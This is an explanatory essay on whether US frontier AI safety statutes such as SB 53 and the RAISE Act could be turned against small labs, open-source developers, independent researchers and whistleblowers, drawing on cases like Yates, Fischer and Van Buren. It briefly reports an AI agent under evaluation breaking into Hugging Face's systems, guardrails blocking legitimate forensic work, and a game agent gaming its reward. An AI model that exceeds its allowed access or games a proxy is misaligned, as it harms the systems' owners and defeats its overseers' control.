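# How AI safety statutes could be turned against the groups they were meant to protect

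## Frontier AI laws and the four groups at issue

The US Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 to restrain industrial monopolies. Four years later the federal government used it to obtain an injunction against the leaders of the Pullman railway strike, and the union president Eugene Debs went to jail for defying the order. The new laws on the most powerful AI models raise a similar worry. Legislators wrote them with a handful of very large companies in mind, but officials, or the companies themselves, might turn them against open-source developers, independent researchers, whistleblowers or small labs.

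### What the laws require

A frontier AI law is a statute that puts safety duties on developers of the general-purpose AI models that require the most computing power, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. California enacted the first in the United States, SB 53, in September 2025. These laws address catastrophic risk, which most American versions define as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For instance, a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or might itself carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. A biased hiring tool or a defamatory chatbot answer falls outside the definition.

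The laws mostly require developers to write things down and publish them. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The framework explains how the developer identifies catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators, secures its unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and governs internal use of its models. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, a developer must also publish a transparency report, a shorter notice on matters such as the model's intended uses. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

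Audits are less common. SB 53 requires none, although its predecessor, SB 1047, would have required one every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the annual audit among the provisions that legislators dropped from SB 53.

Whether a law covers a developer depends on compute, which legislators measure in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer. Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, but a developer can calculate it in advance, before anyone knows how dangerous the finished model will be. A frontier developer's duties then depend on its revenue. In California and New York, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as a large frontier developer and must produce the full framework. A frontier developer with less revenue must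 produce transparency reports and incident reports but no framework.

State attorneys general enforce these laws. California's can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's can seek the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and private citizens have no right to sue. New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to receive reports and write further rules. The state can penalize a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, which the developer writes itself.

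### Which laws are in force

By early December 2026 two American frontier AI laws had taken effect and two more were weeks away.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 1 January 2026 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In force | 1 October 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in force | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet in force | 1 January 2027 |
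| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Pending; a sponsor has issued a revised version | None |

The state dates come from disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a survey by a project that campaigns for clearer rules on reporting security flaws. The survey also found that bills were still pending in Michigan, Massachusetts and New Jersey in August. California's law has been in force for eleven months and Connecticut's for two, so any record of how officials use these statutes is short.

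The texts have also changed during the debate over them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025, then signed the amended, final version on 27 March 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the earlier text covered developers that spent more than $100 million on compute and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The final version adopts California's compute and revenue thresholds but keeps a 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with California's 15 days. Criticism of the RAISE Act from 2025 may therefore concern provisions that no longer exist.

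The European Union's AI Act is much broader, and only part of it concerns general-purpose models. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of the Act with American state bills up to June 2026, found that governments still disagreed on key definitions and on scope. The same small lab can therefore be treated differently under EU and American law.

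The federal position is the least settled. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill tracker LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees that day and lists no action since. As introduced, the bill would create three tiers of duties, rising to continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier for the largest companies. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In exchange, it would preempt, or displace, states' own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

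According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would no longer displace stronger state laws. Neither would two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act (a bipartisan House discussion draft) and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require a licence for each advanced model before release. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act by 4 December, though Trahan said that they were still talking.

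None of this is likely to become law in its present form soon. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats take control of both chambers when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. H.R. 9925 lapses on that date unless Congress passes it first, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who could veto a new bill, has so far preferred self-regulation. In September six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls, which *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes as a self-regulatory framework. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. For now, the binding American laws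 are the state ones.

### The four groups

These laws protect the four groups in different senses, and only whistleblowers are protected in the ordinary sense. A whistleblower is someone who works for an AI company and reports danger or lawbreaking at the company. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against whistleblowers, requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, and entitles whistleblowers who win in court to attorneys' fees. Not every state does the same, and Wiley Rein's account of New York's final law lists no equivalent protections.

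Small labs, meaning companies that build models on far smaller budgets than the market leaders, are largely excluded from these laws, whose thresholds exist mainly for their sake. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill covered a handful of companies, "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem". New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities that do AI research. California's SB 53 adds a possible benefit by setting up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and startups cheaper access to hardware. However, a small lab that grows, or that trains one unusually large model, can lose its exclusion while still being very different from the companies legislators had in mind.

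Open-source developers release open-weight models, which other people can download, run and modify. They range from volunteers who adapt someone else's model to companies that spend billions, so no single threshold suits them all. Much of what they have gained came from the removal of proposed requirements. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Critics objected that this was technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source work, because a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. SB 53 left the requirement out.

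Independent researchers have the least protection. They probe AI models for flaws, or use those models to look for flaws in other software, without working for the developer or a university. None of the ten state measures that disclose.io reviewed makes these researchers liable for anything, but all ten lack a safe harbour, a rule that good-faith security research cannot lead to liability or count as misuse. New York exempts universities but has no similar exemption for people working alone.

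The phrase "meant to protect" is accurate for whistleblowers but overstates what legislators intended for the other groups, which they mostly meant to leave alone. That is a weaker commitment, and a court or an official can more easily overlook it. The groups also overlap. For example, an engineer who leaves a large company, publishes a warning and then releases a small open model has belonged to at least two of them.

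### Three routes to harm

A law can hurt people outside its intended target even if no one misreads it, and even if no case goes to court. It helps to consider three routes to this harm separately, because we can infer little about the others from evidence for one.

Direct enforcement means that an official brings a case against a member of one of the four groups because the law, as written, covers that member. The statutes' narrow scope greatly limits this risk. Their main duties fall on frontier developers, so a researcher who has never trained a large model does not have to publish a framework or report incidents. The plausible defendants are small labs and open-weight developers that cross the compute threshold. Their exposure varies by law. The violations that Wiley Rein lists for New York are violations by large frontier developers, whereas the suspension power in the July FRONTIER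 Act applied to any frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A careful reading of the statutes' definitions can settle most questions about direct enforcement.

Definitions are much less useful for judging the risk of pretextual enforcement, the use of a law for a reason other than the official one. That risk depends more on history and institutions than on wording. Suppose that an attorney general dislikes a developer's public statements and pursues it over a late incident report, while ignoring late reports from its rivals. The violation would be real, but the choice of defendant would be an abuse. Every official who decides which cases to bring has that choice, which lawyers call enforcement discretion. Emergency powers make the problem worse because they take effect before anyone has tested the official's reasons. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could have restricted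 a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. As a safeguard against abuse, the developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary carried the burden of proof, and could then go to court. A company with one product and little cash might still not last that long.

The third route, indirect restriction, requires no action by an official. A regulated company changes its conduct to comply with the law, and the change affects someone else. Disclose.io describes how this could happen to security researchers. Most of the state measures list cyberattacks among the catastrophic risks, so a developer's framework has to address them. The developer then adopts safeguards against cyber misuse, such as filtering out certain requests or training the model to refuse them. But a request to probe a network for weaknesses looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or from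 a tester hired by the network's owner, so the safeguard blocks both. Because a state can penalise a company for departing from its own framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to keep the filter strict and no reason to argue for an exception for researchers.

Disclose.io acknowledges the weak point in that chain. No statute requires a filter, and the large companies were already refusing such requests before legislators drafted any of these bills. It is reasonable to infer that the laws make the refusals stricter, but this is still an inference.

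The harm a blunt safeguard can do is easier to show. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the intrusion with leading commercial models, the providers' guardrails blocked their requests. They finished the forensic work with an open-weight model on their own machines. Only California's law, of the four state laws, was in force at the time, and the episode is not evidence that a statute caused the refusals. But it shows that the groups' interests can depend on one another. The investigators were able to finish because somebody had released a capable model for anyone to download, and a law that discouraged such releases would have taken away that fallback as well.

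## Why laws reach people their authors did not have in mind

Legislators tend to write a law after a particular scandal or accident, but they write it in general words, and courts enforce those words. Officials then choose whom to pursue among everyone the words cover. Most legal theory about unintended targets starts from these two facts, so it applies much more to direct and pretextual enforcement than to indirect restriction.

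### Text and purpose

In 1991, male coworkers on an oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico assaulted Joseph Oncale and threatened him with rape. He sued his employer, Sundowner, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination at work because of sex. The lower courts held that Title VII gave a man no claim for harassment by other men. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services, Inc.* (1998). Justice Antonin Scalia acknowledged that harassment of men by men was not the main problem Congress had in mind in 1964, but wrote that "statutory prohibitions often go beyond the principal evil to cover reasonably comparable evils". He added that people are bound by the text of a law rather than the chief concerns of the legislators who passed it.

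Sundowner was an unintended target, but the result is easy to defend because what happened to Oncale closely resembles the harm Congress had in mind. Cases are harder when a law's words cover conduct that looks nothing like the original problem.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act produced two such cases. Congress passed it in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal and its auditor turned out to have destroyed documents. One provision threatens up to 20 years in prison for anyone who destroys or conceals "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. Five years later, an officer boarded John Yates's fishing boat and measured 72 red grouper shorter than the 20-inch legal minimum. Keeping them was a civil offence, punishable by a fine or a suspended licence. The officer told Yates to leave the fish in crates until he reached port, but Yates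 had a crewman throw them overboard and replace them with other fish. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Sarbanes-Oxley provision, arguing that a fish is a tangible object. By then regulators had lowered the minimum to 18 inches, which all the measured fish would have met. The trial court sentenced him to 30 days in jail.

In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out that conviction by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for four justices, held that "tangible object" in this provision meant something people use to record or preserve information, such as a hard drive. She relied on the neighbouring words ("record" and "document"), on the section's heading, which mentions only records, and on another provision of the same Act that would have been redundant if this one covered every object. If any doubt remained, she would have applied the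 rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote on narrower grounds, pointing out that the phrase "makes a false entry in" does not fit a fish. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, replied that a term can be broad without being ambiguous. She thought the provision was a bad law that gave prosecutors too much leverage, but not one that judges could rewrite.

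The second case concerned a neighbouring clause, which follows one about destroying records and punishes anyone who corruptly "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes any official proceeding". The Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) lists earlier prosecutions under it, including one for tipping off the target of a grand jury about an undercover operation. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, prosecutors used it far more widely, against around 350 of the almost 1,500 people arrested, according to Balls & Strikes, a legal commentary site. One of the 350 was Joseph Fischer, a former police officer.

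In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled for Fischer by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts read "otherwise" in light of the preceding clause, so prosecutors must show that a defendant impaired, or tried to impair, records or other things for use in the proceeding. He thought it unlikely that Congress had responded to Enron with a catch-all under which activists and lobbyists could go to prison for decades. Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, arguing that the word "corruptly" already protected people who lobby or protest lawfully. She wrote that "statutes often go further than the problem that inspired them" (quoted in Cho 2024, Ohio State Law Journal Online), a point very close to Scalia's in *Oncale*.

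Both defendants won, and other cases also show that judges notice when prosecutors stretch a serious criminal statute. This is a serious objection to the idea that a law's text always reaches further than its purpose. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court refused to apply a chemical weapons statute to a woman who had used toxic chemicals to give another person minor burns. Pierce, in *The Court and Overcriminalization*, describes *Bond* and *Yates* as prosecutions of "a small-time individual with a big-time statute". The Court also narrowed the main federal computer-crime law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

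This narrowing is only limited comfort to a potential defendant, however, because it is hard to predict. Five justices sat in both *Yates* and *Fischer*, and two of them switched sides. Clarence Thomas favoured the broad reading in *Yates* and the narrow one in *Fischer*, while Sonia Sotomayor did the reverse. *Statutory Interpretation — Textualism — Fischer v. United States* (2024), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, points out that several justices in the *Fischer* majority had earlier endorsed Scalia's refusal to limit a statute to the problem that prompted it, and concludes that *Fischer* left open when judges may consider that problem.

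Courts can also take years to narrow a law. Yates won almost five years after he was indicted, and he still had a second conviction, for destroying property to prevent its seizure, which he had not contested. Frontier AI laws impose civil penalties, so a developer could not count on the rule of lenity. But state courts will interpret the state laws, and California courts readily consult legislative history when a text is ambiguous. A small lab there might find it easier than Fischer did to argue from what legislators were trying to do.

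### Why legislators write broad offences

Judges would not have to narrow statutes as much if legislators wrote them more precisely. William Stuntz, a Harvard criminal-law scholar, explained in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001) why legislators often have no reason to do so.

He argues that legislators and prosecutors both have incentives to favour broad offences. After a scandal, a legislator earns credit for creating a new offence and risks blame if a wrongdoer later escapes through a gap in it. A broad offence leaves fewer gaps and carries little risk for the legislator, because an unpopular prosecution will look like the prosecutor's mistake. Prosecutors like broad offences because they are easier to prove. They also benefit when several offences cover the same act, because a defendant facing several charges is more likely to plead guilty to one of them. Courts might resist,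 but they can only interpret the offences legislators write. Over time the criminal code comes to cover far more conduct than anyone expects the state to punish, and prosecutors decide which part of it to enforce.

*Yates* fits this account well. Prosecutors could charge one act, throwing fish into the sea, under two statutes with maximum sentences of five and 20 years. Kagan noted that a third provision, the clause on destroying records and other objects, might also have applied.

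The argument transfers less well to frontier AI laws. Stuntz was writing about ordinary crime, where the people who will one day face charges rarely have lobbyists, whereas AI developers have many. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review, recounts that an early version of California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one above the compute threshold. Legislators removed that clause after technology firms and trade associations objected. More than 140 startups also made their views known by signing an open letter from the investor Y Combinator. The pressure on the bill therefore favored narrower text, the opposite of what Stuntz's model would predict.

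But lobbying narrows a law for the people who lobby. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that large technology companies tend to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because each company has a lot at stake while the public's interest is divided among many people. If that is right, independent researchers and employees should fare worse than startups when laws are drafted. The lack of any safe harbour for researchers in the state bills is consistent with this.

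### Why a defendant can rarely prove selective enforcement

Once a law clearly covers someone, their remaining defence is that the official enforcing it chose them for an improper reason. American courts recognise this defence but make it very difficult to use.

The leading case on selective prosecution is *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). Black defendants charged with federal crack cocaine offences in Los Angeles argued that the government had selected them by race. They asked for the prosecutors' records and offered evidence that the defendant was black in all 24 such cases the local federal defender's office had closed in 1991. The Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that this was not enough even to obtain the records. Defendants must first produce some evidence that the government could have prosecuted similar people of another race and did not. To win, they must then prove both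 a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose.

The best evidence about cases that prosecutors declined is in the prosecutors' files, but under this rule a defendant cannot see the files without already having some of that evidence. The Court adopted the rule because it presumes that prosecutors act properly, and because it worried that routine demands for their files would slow down enforcement and expose their strategy.

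Claims of retaliation for speech face a similar obstacle. Police arrested Russell Bartlett for disorderly conduct at a winter sports festival in Alaska, and he said that an officer taunted him for refusing to talk earlier. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a claim of retaliatory arrest generally fails if the police had probable cause. The Court made an exception for people who can show objectively that officers do not usually arrest others for the same thing. Its example was a vocal critic of the police who is arrested for jaywalking at a crossing where jaywalking is common. In *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024), the Court loosened the exception slightly, so that the person arrested need not find someone who did almost exactly the same thing and was not arrested.

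A small lab would therefore struggle to show that an attorney general had pursued it over a late incident report because of its public statements. *Armstrong* and *Nieves* concern prosecutions and arrests, but courts ask for a similar comparison in civil cases. The lab would need to find another frontier developer that had also reported late but had heard nothing from the state. There are few frontier developers, and the lab might have no way to learn when the others filed. It might also be unable to afford litigation, unlike a rich company such as Anthropic, which in 2026 litigated its claim that the federal government had retaliated against it.

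Under these rules, few claims of selective enforcement would succeed even if abuse were common, so the small number of successful claims is poor evidence that officials behave well.

### Rules built on proxies

A law can also reach the wrong people without any ill will, because lawmakers had to regulate something measurable in place of what they cared about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, borrows a term from AI research for this. Engineers call a system misspecified when they reward it for a proxy goal and it pursues the proxy at the expense of the real goal. In the paper's best-known example, researchers rewarded an AI player of a boat-racing game for its score, and it drove in circles collecting points without finishing the race. The paper calls a legal rule misspecified when it relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose.

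Such a rule is overinclusive if it covers conduct its purpose gives no reason to cover, and underinclusive if it misses conduct it should cover. Some of both is normal and worth accepting. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour stops some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily than an instruction to drive safely.

Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars was clearly overinclusive. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle also covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the state nearly imposed its driverless-car rules on ordinary motorists. Commentators noticed soon after enactment, and the legislature replaced the law. American export controls on supercomputers became overinclusive more gradually. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary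 computers kept catching up, and by the end of 2000 officials had raised the figure to 85,000 million. Buyers could evade that limit anyway by linking cheaper machines together, but the government kept this type of threshold until 2006.

The compute threshold in frontier AI laws is the same kind of proxy, and crossing it is getting cheaper. *Boiler Wrecks* cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model with 10^26 FLOP would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029, halving roughly every two years. If that trend continued, the cost would drop below $10 million in the early 2030s, and many companies that nobody would now call frontier developers could afford it.

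Falling compute prices can narrow or widen a law's reach, depending on how legislators combine its tests. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million, so falling prices would have released developers from the law. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by compute alone, so falling prices will bring in smaller developers, although its revenue test spares them the heaviest duties. Better training methods also let developers build more capable models with less compute, so some dangerous models may stay below the threshold. Legislators may be tempted to lower the threshold to catch those models, which would bring in more small labs.

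### New officials, same text

In Stuntz's account, legislators accept broad offences because they expect prosecutors to use them sparingly, but the officials they have in mind are eventually replaced. The clause in *Fischer* has not changed since 2002. For almost two decades prosecutors used it mostly against people who interfered with evidence or investigations. Under President Biden they charged hundreds of rioters with it. On 20 January 2025 President Trump pardoned most of the January 6 defendants and told the Justice Department to drop the pending cases. The wording of the clause explains very little of the difference between these decisions.

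Frontier AI laws are open to the same swings. Voters elect the attorneys general of California, New York, Connecticut and Illinois, and a candidate may campaign on being tougher or gentler with AI companies. A sponsor's assurance that a bill covers only a handful of companies does not bind the people who later enforce the law. New York's new office can also write further rules, so parts of the law may change without another legislative vote.

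### The case for breadth

Narrow drafting can also harm people, by letting offenders go. Kagan listed three defendants whom the Enron provision had properly covered and the narrow reading would not: one had burned a corpse to thwart a murder investigation, another had altered a cement mixer after it cut off a worker's fingers, and a third had repainted a van to hide evidence of a fatal arson. Ginsburg answered that prosecutors had also convicted all three of other crimes, with long sentences or large fines. Her answer holds for those cases only because other statutes were broad enough to cover what the defendants had done. Prosecutors applying the first statutes on a new technology have fewer related laws to fall back on.

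*The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes a law that failed because it was too specific. In 1992 Congress regulated home copying of music on the assumption that digital audio tape would become the standard. The law's definition left out recordings on computer hard drives, so when record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the law did not apply. It was obsolete within six years. A frontier AI law that named only the accidents people could imagine in 2025 might fail for the same reason.

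Dickinson proposes to avoid the choice by leaving new technology mostly to old, general laws, such as those on fraud and injury, which apply to everyone whether or not the government likes them. Generality makes it harder to write a law against a disfavoured company, but officials can still enforce a general law against one, and the obstruction clause in *Fischer* was about as general as a statute can be.

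### The missing base rate

Nearly every case here is famous because something went wrong. Legal scholars rarely write about an ordinary fraudster who deserved an obstruction charge. Finding out how often a law hits unintended targets would require reviewing every enforcement action under it and working out what share of the defendants were people its drafters did not have in mind. Nobody has such a figure for laws in general. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls its examples representative and argues that rules for emerging technologies are especially prone to misfire, but it does not count the rules that worked and acknowledges that it makes no in-depth comparison with other fields.

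Famous cases overstate the danger if for each one there are thousands of unremarkable prosecutions, but they understate it if most people whom officials wrongly pursue plead guilty, settle or close their business. None of those outcomes produces a Supreme Court opinion. Stuntz's account of plea bargaining gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously, but it does not include an estimate of how many such people there are.

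Theory can therefore identify features that make a law easier to misuse, such as catch-all wording, heavy penalties, overlapping charges and thresholds whose reach changes over time. It can also rule out the assumption that a law will be applied only to the people its drafters had in mind. It cannot give the probability of misuse for SB 53 or the RAISE Act, whose main duties fall on a few companies that can afford excellent lawyers. The closest available evidence on that question is the record of older laws that officials and companies used against programmers, researchers and workers.

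## Computer-crime and copyright laws used against security researchers

Security researchers attack software to find out how it fails, often without asking the company that made it. Independent AI researchers do much the same to models. In the United States, two federal laws have made this work risky for decades. Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to stop hackers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to stop piracy. Prosecutors and companies have also used both laws against people who had little in common with hackers or pirates.

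### What counts as unauthorised access

Congress passed the forerunner of the CFAA in 1984, after a series of electronic break-ins and the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Sgarro (2020) traces the law's expansion in *Debugging the CFAA's Hybrid Structure*. The 1984 version covered only national security secrets, personal financial records and government computers, and prosecutors used it against one person. Congress added new offences in 1986 and gave victims a right to sue in 1994. In 1996 it extended the main provision to anyone who obtains any information from a "protected computer". That term covers every computer used in interstate commerce, and so practically every computer on the internet.

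The line between crime and ordinary use then depended on two phrases. The first, accessing a computer "without authorization", suits an outsider who breaks in, but the Act does not define it. The second, "exceeding authorized access", covers an insider who uses permitted access to obtain or alter information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Neither phrase specifies how an owner withholds authorisation. If only a technical barrier such as a password can do so, people generally know when they lack authorisation. If terms of service can do so too, website owners in effect write criminal law, and someone who lies about their age to open an account may have committed a federal offence.

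Congress tried to avoid this problem in 1986 by deleting language from the 1984 text that covered people who used their access "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend". A passage in the Senate committee's report described the change as removing "one of the murkier grounds of liability". Prosecutors later argued for this kind of liability anyway.

### Drew, Swartz and Auernheimer

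In 2006 Lori Drew, a mother in Missouri, helped to create a MySpace profile for a fictional teenage boy to deceive Megan Meier, a 13-year-old neighbour who had fallen out with Drew's daughter. Megan killed herself after the "boy" turned on her. Missouri prosecutors found no state law that covered Drew's conduct, so in 2008 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace was based, charged her with conspiracy and three CFAA felonies. They argued that MySpace's terms required truthful registration details, so Drew's use of its servers was unauthorised. The jury acquitted her of the CFAA felonies but convicted her of misdemeanours. Judge George Wu threw out those convictions in August 2009. He held that the law would be unconstitutionally vague if deliberately breaching a website's terms were enough for a crime, because it would make criminals of a great many ordinary users.

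Aaron Swartz was a programmer who campaigned for free access to research. In late 2010 he connected a laptop to the network of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and began downloading millions of articles from JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals. JSTOR and MIT blocked the laptop several times, but Swartz changed its addresses and eventually plugged it directly into the network inside a wiring closet. Prosecutors charged him in July 2011 with wire fraud and CFAA offences, and a year later raised the counts from four to 13.

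Sgarro writes that Swartz faced up to 50 years in prison for publicly releasing the papers, but Swartz never released them. Prosecutors alleged that he meant to, but he had returned his copies to JSTOR, which did not want to pursue the matter. Prosecutors offered him a plea deal of about six months, which he turned down. He killed himself in January 2013, three months before his trial. The government then dropped the case, so no court decided whether his access was unauthorised. Few defendants receive anything near the statutory maximum, but the gap between six months and 50 years illustrates the leverage that Stuntz described.

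In 2010 Daniel Spitler, an associate of Andrew Auernheimer, found a security flaw in an AT&T website, which returned an iPad owner's email address to anyone who entered the right serial number in a web address. Spitler wrote a script that guessed serial numbers and collected about 114,000 addresses. Auernheimer passed them to the news site Gawker, which reported the flaw. Prosecutors in New Jersey charged him with identity fraud and conspiracy to access AT&T's servers without authorisation. A jury convicted him in November 2012, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months. In April 2014, after Auernheimer had spent about a year in prison, a federal appeals court vacated the conviction because neither the two men nor the servers had been in New Jersey. The court did not decide whether the access was a crime, although it remarked in a footnote that the script had collected only what AT&T had unintentionally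 published.

Prosecutors had reasons to bring each case. A child had died after Drew's deception, and no other statute seemed to cover what Drew did. Swartz kept downloading after repeated blocks, which led JSTOR to cut off all of MIT for several days. Auernheimer took far more data than he needed to prove the flaw and went to the press without first telling AT&T himself. The government also had chat logs in which he and Spitler discussed profiting from a fall in AT&T's share price. None of the three was a conventional security researcher, who reports a flaw to the company and allows time for a fix.

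In 2000, Bret McDanel emailed the customers of his former employer, a messaging company called Tornado Development, to warn them about a flaw that exposed their messages. Prosecutors charged him under the damage provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, arguing that news of the flaw impaired the integrity of the system. A judge convicted him in 2002. In 2003, after McDanel had served his 16-month sentence, the government conceded on appeal that it had misread the statute and asked the court to reverse the conviction.

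In these cases, one vague term could support very different legal theories, and a successful defence often came too late to help the defendant much. The cases do not show that prosecutors routinely pursue researchers.

### What Van Buren settled

By 2021 the federal appeals courts had disagreed for years about what "exceeds authorized access" means in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), so misusing an employer's database could be a federal crime in Georgia but not in California. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for about $5,000, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who may obtain information for some purposes does not violate the CFAA by obtaining it for a forbidden one. Mann, in *Diverse six-justice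 majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*, called this the Court's first serious look at the Act, then 37 years old.

Justice Barrett's majority opinion relied heavily on the word "so" in the phrase "not entitled so to obtain". The government read "so" as covering the circumstances of the search, including the reason for it. Barrett read it as referring only to the means, which was a computer the person already had permission to access. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes her test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a given part of a system. She also relied on the words Congress deleted in 1986, and warned that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

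Justice Thomas, writing for the three dissenters, drew on ordinary property law, according to a summary by Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases. A valet may park a customer's car but may not take it for a joyride, and Thomas saw no reason to treat data differently. On this view, the majority left a real wrong, a policeman selling confidential records, outside the main federal statute on computer misuse.

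The Court did not define a gate, and Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that the opinion leaves open how a wrongdoer must get around one. In a footnote, the majority declined to decide whether only technical barriers count or whether contracts and policies can also close a gate. Drew would have a much stronger defence today, but Swartz might not, because he evaded technical blocks. Auernheimer's case would depend on whether an unpublished web address is a gate. In 2022 the appeals court for the western states held, in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, that collecting data from public web pages probably does not violate the Act. That ruling helps researchers who study public pages, but it is less useful for security testing, which often involves getting past a barrier to show that it is weak.

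### The 2022 charging policy

The government asked the Supreme Court justices to be reassured by its policy on when to bring charges, but they were not. The policy at the time said only that prosecution "may not be warranted" for a mere breach of terms of service, so prosecutors could still bring charges.

The department replaced its charging policy on 19 May 2022, less than a year after the decision. Under the current text, in the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a section of its manual for federal prosecutors, prosecutors "should decline" a case if the evidence shows that the defendant carried out, and intended, good-faith security research. To qualify, the person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results primarily to make that kind of product, or its users, safer. Someone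 who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify. Given the chat logs, Auernheimer might well have failed this test.

Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said when she announced the policy that the Department of Justice had "never been interested in prosecuting good-faith computer security research as a crime". McDanel's conviction is hard to reconcile with that statement, but the policy does constrain prosecutors. They must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before charging anyone under the Act. If the specialists object in writing, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General before going ahead, and they need approval for "exceeds authorized access" charges.

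Justice Department policy gives good-faith security researchers weaker protection than people who merely break a website's rules. The department says it "will not" bring cases based only on a breach of a public website's terms. It says only that prosecutors "should" decline to prosecute good-faith research, and lists this last among eight factors for them to consider.

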